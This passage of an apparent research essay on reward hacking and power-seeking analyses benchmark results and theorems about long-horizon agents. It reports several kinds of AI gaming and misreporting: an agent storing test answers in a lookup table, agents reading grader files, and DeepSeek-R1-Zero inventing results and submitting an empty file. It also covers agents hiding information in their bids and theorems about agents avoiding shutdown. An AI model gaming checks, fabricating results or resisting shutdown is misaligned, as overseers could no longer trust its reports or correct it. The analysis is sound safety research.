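In the worst case, an agent writing a compiler saved the expected results of the visible tests in a 2,900-line table and looked them up. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. We can apply the three-step proof directly, with the hidden pass rate as the true reward. A reference program passes every visible and hidden test, so the visible tests don't undervalue the best policy. The agent's visible score is 0.03 below the best possible, and the visible tests overvalue its work by 0.97. These add up to its regret of 1.

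The search program that managed the agent had already found a genuine compiler, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The program selected the table instead because the table scored higher on the visible tests.

Deliberate exploits like this were rare, though. More often, agents wrote features that worked separately but failed when combined. One database program passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. An honest programmer who found the task too hard could produce the same gap, and weaker models did have larger gaps. The gap therefore reflects both gaming and ordinary failure, and larger programs may just be harder to write.

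Giving the agents more attempts didn't reliably close the gap, and in several settings the largest gaps widened. Adding visible tests that combined features narrowed the gap from 35 to 9 points for a database but widened it by 25 points for the compiler.

Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, counted how often agents exploited shortcuts they might come across during tasks involving files and data. In one task, the agent has to search a large log for certain entries, but a file meant for the grader already lists the answers. Exploit rates among 13 models ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The rate was 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3, which shares a base model with R1-Zero but had much less reinforcement learning. Their later training also differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

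To represent longer work, Thaman joined steps into chains of up to seven, in which each step needs the results of earlier ones. Longer chains had more exploits, and the average rate for chains of five was 8.1%. But this would happen even if length had no effect on the agent's behaviour at each step. With a constant 1.7% chance of an exploit per step, about 8% of five-step chains and 11% of seven-step chains would contain one. Longer chains also include different kinds of steps, such as the fifth, which is an evaluation on hidden data. Each model ran only five chains of each length.

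Models that almost never exploited the standard tasks did so more often on harder versions. Thaman suggests that their training suppresses exploits only while they can still find an honest solution. That fits the agent with a 99% success rate per step, which switched to the exploit once honest work became unlikely to succeed. Because difficulty affects exploit rates, a study of task length has to control for it. Simple measures to secure the environment, such as removing access to the grader's files, cut exploit rates by 88%.

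Longer training does not mean longer tasks. *ViCo* (2026) doubled the training steps for a program that reproduces charts as code, and found no clear divergence between the training reward and an independent judge's scores. The task itself stayed the same, so the result is not evidence about the effect of planning further ahead.

None of these measurements separates the effect of the horizon from the effects of task difficulty and model ability. Doing so would require keeping the task and the model fixed and varying only how far ahead training makes the agent look. Farquhar and colleagues did this, but in a small grid rather than with a language model. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) predicts that exploits will be more pronounced in long tasks with many actions, but leaves the question to future work.

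### Do errors push agents in the same direction?

So far, each faulty reward has led to its own kind of bad behaviour. In 2021, Alex Turner and colleagues argued that far-sighted agents with very different rewards would often act alike by keeping their options open. If so, different mistakes in the reward could have similar results over a long horizon.

Suppose an agent can either shut down for good or enter a room with nine states, where it can move freely or stay in any state. Each state, including shutdown, has a reward drawn independently from the same distribution. A very short-sighted agent compares shutdown only with the first state in the room, so it shuts down half the time. If the agent is very far-sighted, it compares shutdown with the best of the nine states and shuts down only one time in ten.

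*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) gives a simplified account of theorems by Turner and colleagues. They define the power of a state as the average, over possible rewards, of the best value available from it, leaving out the reward for the state itself and rescaling by (1 − γ)/γ, where γ is the discount factor. Suppose two actions lead to separate parts of the environment, and the first part offers every pattern of visits that the second does, once the states are relabelled. Then at least as many reassignments of rewards to states make the first action optimal as make the second optimal. This holds at every γ below 1. Turner and colleagues conjecture that for γ near 1, optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents.

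Thorstad objects that avoiding shutdown falls far short of disempowering humanity, the outcome the theorems are supposed to help explain. Power in the theorems' sense is only the ability to achieve one's goals, whatever they are, and an agent that wants to help people also benefits from it. Taking control of everything might even reduce an agent's options, for example by leaving fewer others to interact with.

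His second objection replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. By the same theorem, most rewards now favour entering Dreamland. In the example above, the far-sighted agent would enter a Dreamland of 90 states 91% of the time. If the theorem predicts real behaviour, designers can easily make agents harmless. But if a sensible agent would treat all of Dreamland as one dull outcome, counting states doesn't predict what it will do.

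The third objection is that swapping an agent's rewards doesn't show that its training could easily have produced the swapped values. An agent that values shutdown at 3 and its best alternative at 2 per step will shut down, but swapping the 3 with a 2 elsewhere can make it avoid shutdown. Similarly, Thorstad argues, a person who helps an old lady across the street wasn't merely lucky not to want to rob her.

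The bound makes the third objection more precise. This agent's choice changes only if the proxy is wrong by at least 0.5 per step, in opposite directions for the two options. That threshold is the same at every horizon because both options last forever. Small errors therefore don't push agents away from shutdown, even if they occur in every state, and counting all possible rewards overstates the danger from a proxy that is nearly right. The argument is more worrying when a proxy is accurate only on familiar states. If the proxy overrates just one of an agent's many other options, the agent may avoid shutdown, and there is only one shutdown state that the proxy could overrate instead.

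### Agents that are not optimal planners

The theorems and most of the examples assume that the agent finds the best policy for its reward. Thorstad notes that it may not be obvious that artificial agents have goals and optimise them.

The regret bound depends less on this assumption than the other results do, because an agent that scores δ below the best possible proxy score adds only δ to the bound. A developer can sometimes measure δ without knowing how the agent makes decisions. In the compiler example, the pass rate was 97%, so δ was 0.03. When agents score close to the maximum on a proxy, the bound is nearly the same whether they plan, imitate or search at random.

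Predictions about when an agent will switch to a bad policy are less reliable. Farquhar and colleagues ran an experiment in which two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. The agents could have earned more by taking turns to win at very low prices, and the team expected ordinary training to teach them this. The agents tried it, and some hid information about their limits in the size of their bids, but they always went back to bidding competitively, as they did under MONA. The team thinks the most likely cause was a problem with the training set-up, and left the experiment out of the main results.

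A trained network may also pursue something other than its reward, even when the reward is correct. Thorstad describes an agent that was trained to open chests with keys but came to value the keys themselves. In places with many keys, it collected them and ignored the chests. Nobody wrote down the goal that such a network learned, and the bound would apply only if R̂ stood for that goal.

MONA's short-sighted training removes the incentive to plan exploits over several steps, but Farquhar and colleagues point out that a model trained one step at a time can still act on long-term plans. Language models, for example, learn by predicting one small piece of text at a time, yet they write coherent paragraphs. A model that has acquired its own goals in some other way may pursue multi-step exploits that its training never rewarded.

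Thorstad draws a more hopeful conclusion from the gap between reward and behaviour. He asked GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. The model refused to consider infecting people with tumours to speed up research. He argues that systems with this much moral understanding are less likely to exploit a badly stated goal.

An agent's answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of what it does during a task. In one of Thaman's tests, DeepSeek-R1-Zero had to train and evaluate a statistical model. It read the program that would check its submission and saw that the program never loaded the model. It then invented plausible results and submitted an empty file. In its reasoning, it described this as a way to produce a valid submission in the time available. Across the benchmark, agents explicitly justified 72% of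 exploits in their written reasoning.
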